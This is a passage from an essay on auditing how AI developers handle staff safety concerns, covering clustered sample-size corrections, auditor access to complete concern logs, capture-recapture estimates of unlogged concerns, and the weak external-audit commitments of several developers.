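Studying teams instead of companies would also provide more data. If each of the nine developers had 50 teams, they would provide 450 team-years annually, and the comparison between 5% and 10% would take about two years. But teams in one company share executives, tools and deadlines, so they tend to fail together. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of teams in each company and ρ is how alike those teams are. With 50 teams and a ρ of only 0.05, the factor is 3.45, and the study would take between six and seven years.

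That correction applies when researchers assign whole companies to one group or the other. They could avoid most of it by comparing teams within the same company, but the result would be more useful to the company than to a regulator choosing which developer to inspect. It can also be hard to say which team was responsible for a failure. The early signals at OpenAI, for example, reached three different groups of staff.

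### Auditors with the full log

An outside auditor could learn more from one company's complete records than from a few published percentages about all nine. She could sample concerns at random, including those that managers rejected, and have specialists grade each response without telling them whether a failure followed. She could also check whether the log is complete, since it may omit concerns that employees emailed directly to an executive, as the two at OpenAI reportedly did.

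Auditors could estimate how many concerns are missing from a company's log with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, return them to the lake, catch a second batch and see how many are marked. Suppose a company's log holds 60 concerns, and confidential interviews with staff uncover 40, of which 10 are also in the log. The estimated total is 60 × 40 ÷ 10, or 240, so the log contains about a quarter of them. The true total is probably higher, because people willing to talk to an auditor are also more likely to have used the official channel.

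Few developers have promised anything close to this. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 the highest score for external audit because it commits to an annual one, though the audit checks compliance with G42's framework. Anthropic committed to a review roughly once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that every concern got a reply on time without checking whether the replies were right. In the Future of Life Institute index, all nine companies scored 0 for independent certification of their whistleblowing systems.

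An auditor would also need to choose which period to examine. The dates OpenAI set for METR and Redwood Research left out the first sighting of the message board. Wider access could expose staff, however, because a concern about one test may identify its author even without a name. Some staff might stop writing reports if they thought outsiders would read them. The auditor would need to read the log under a duty of confidence and publish only totals large enough to hide individuals.
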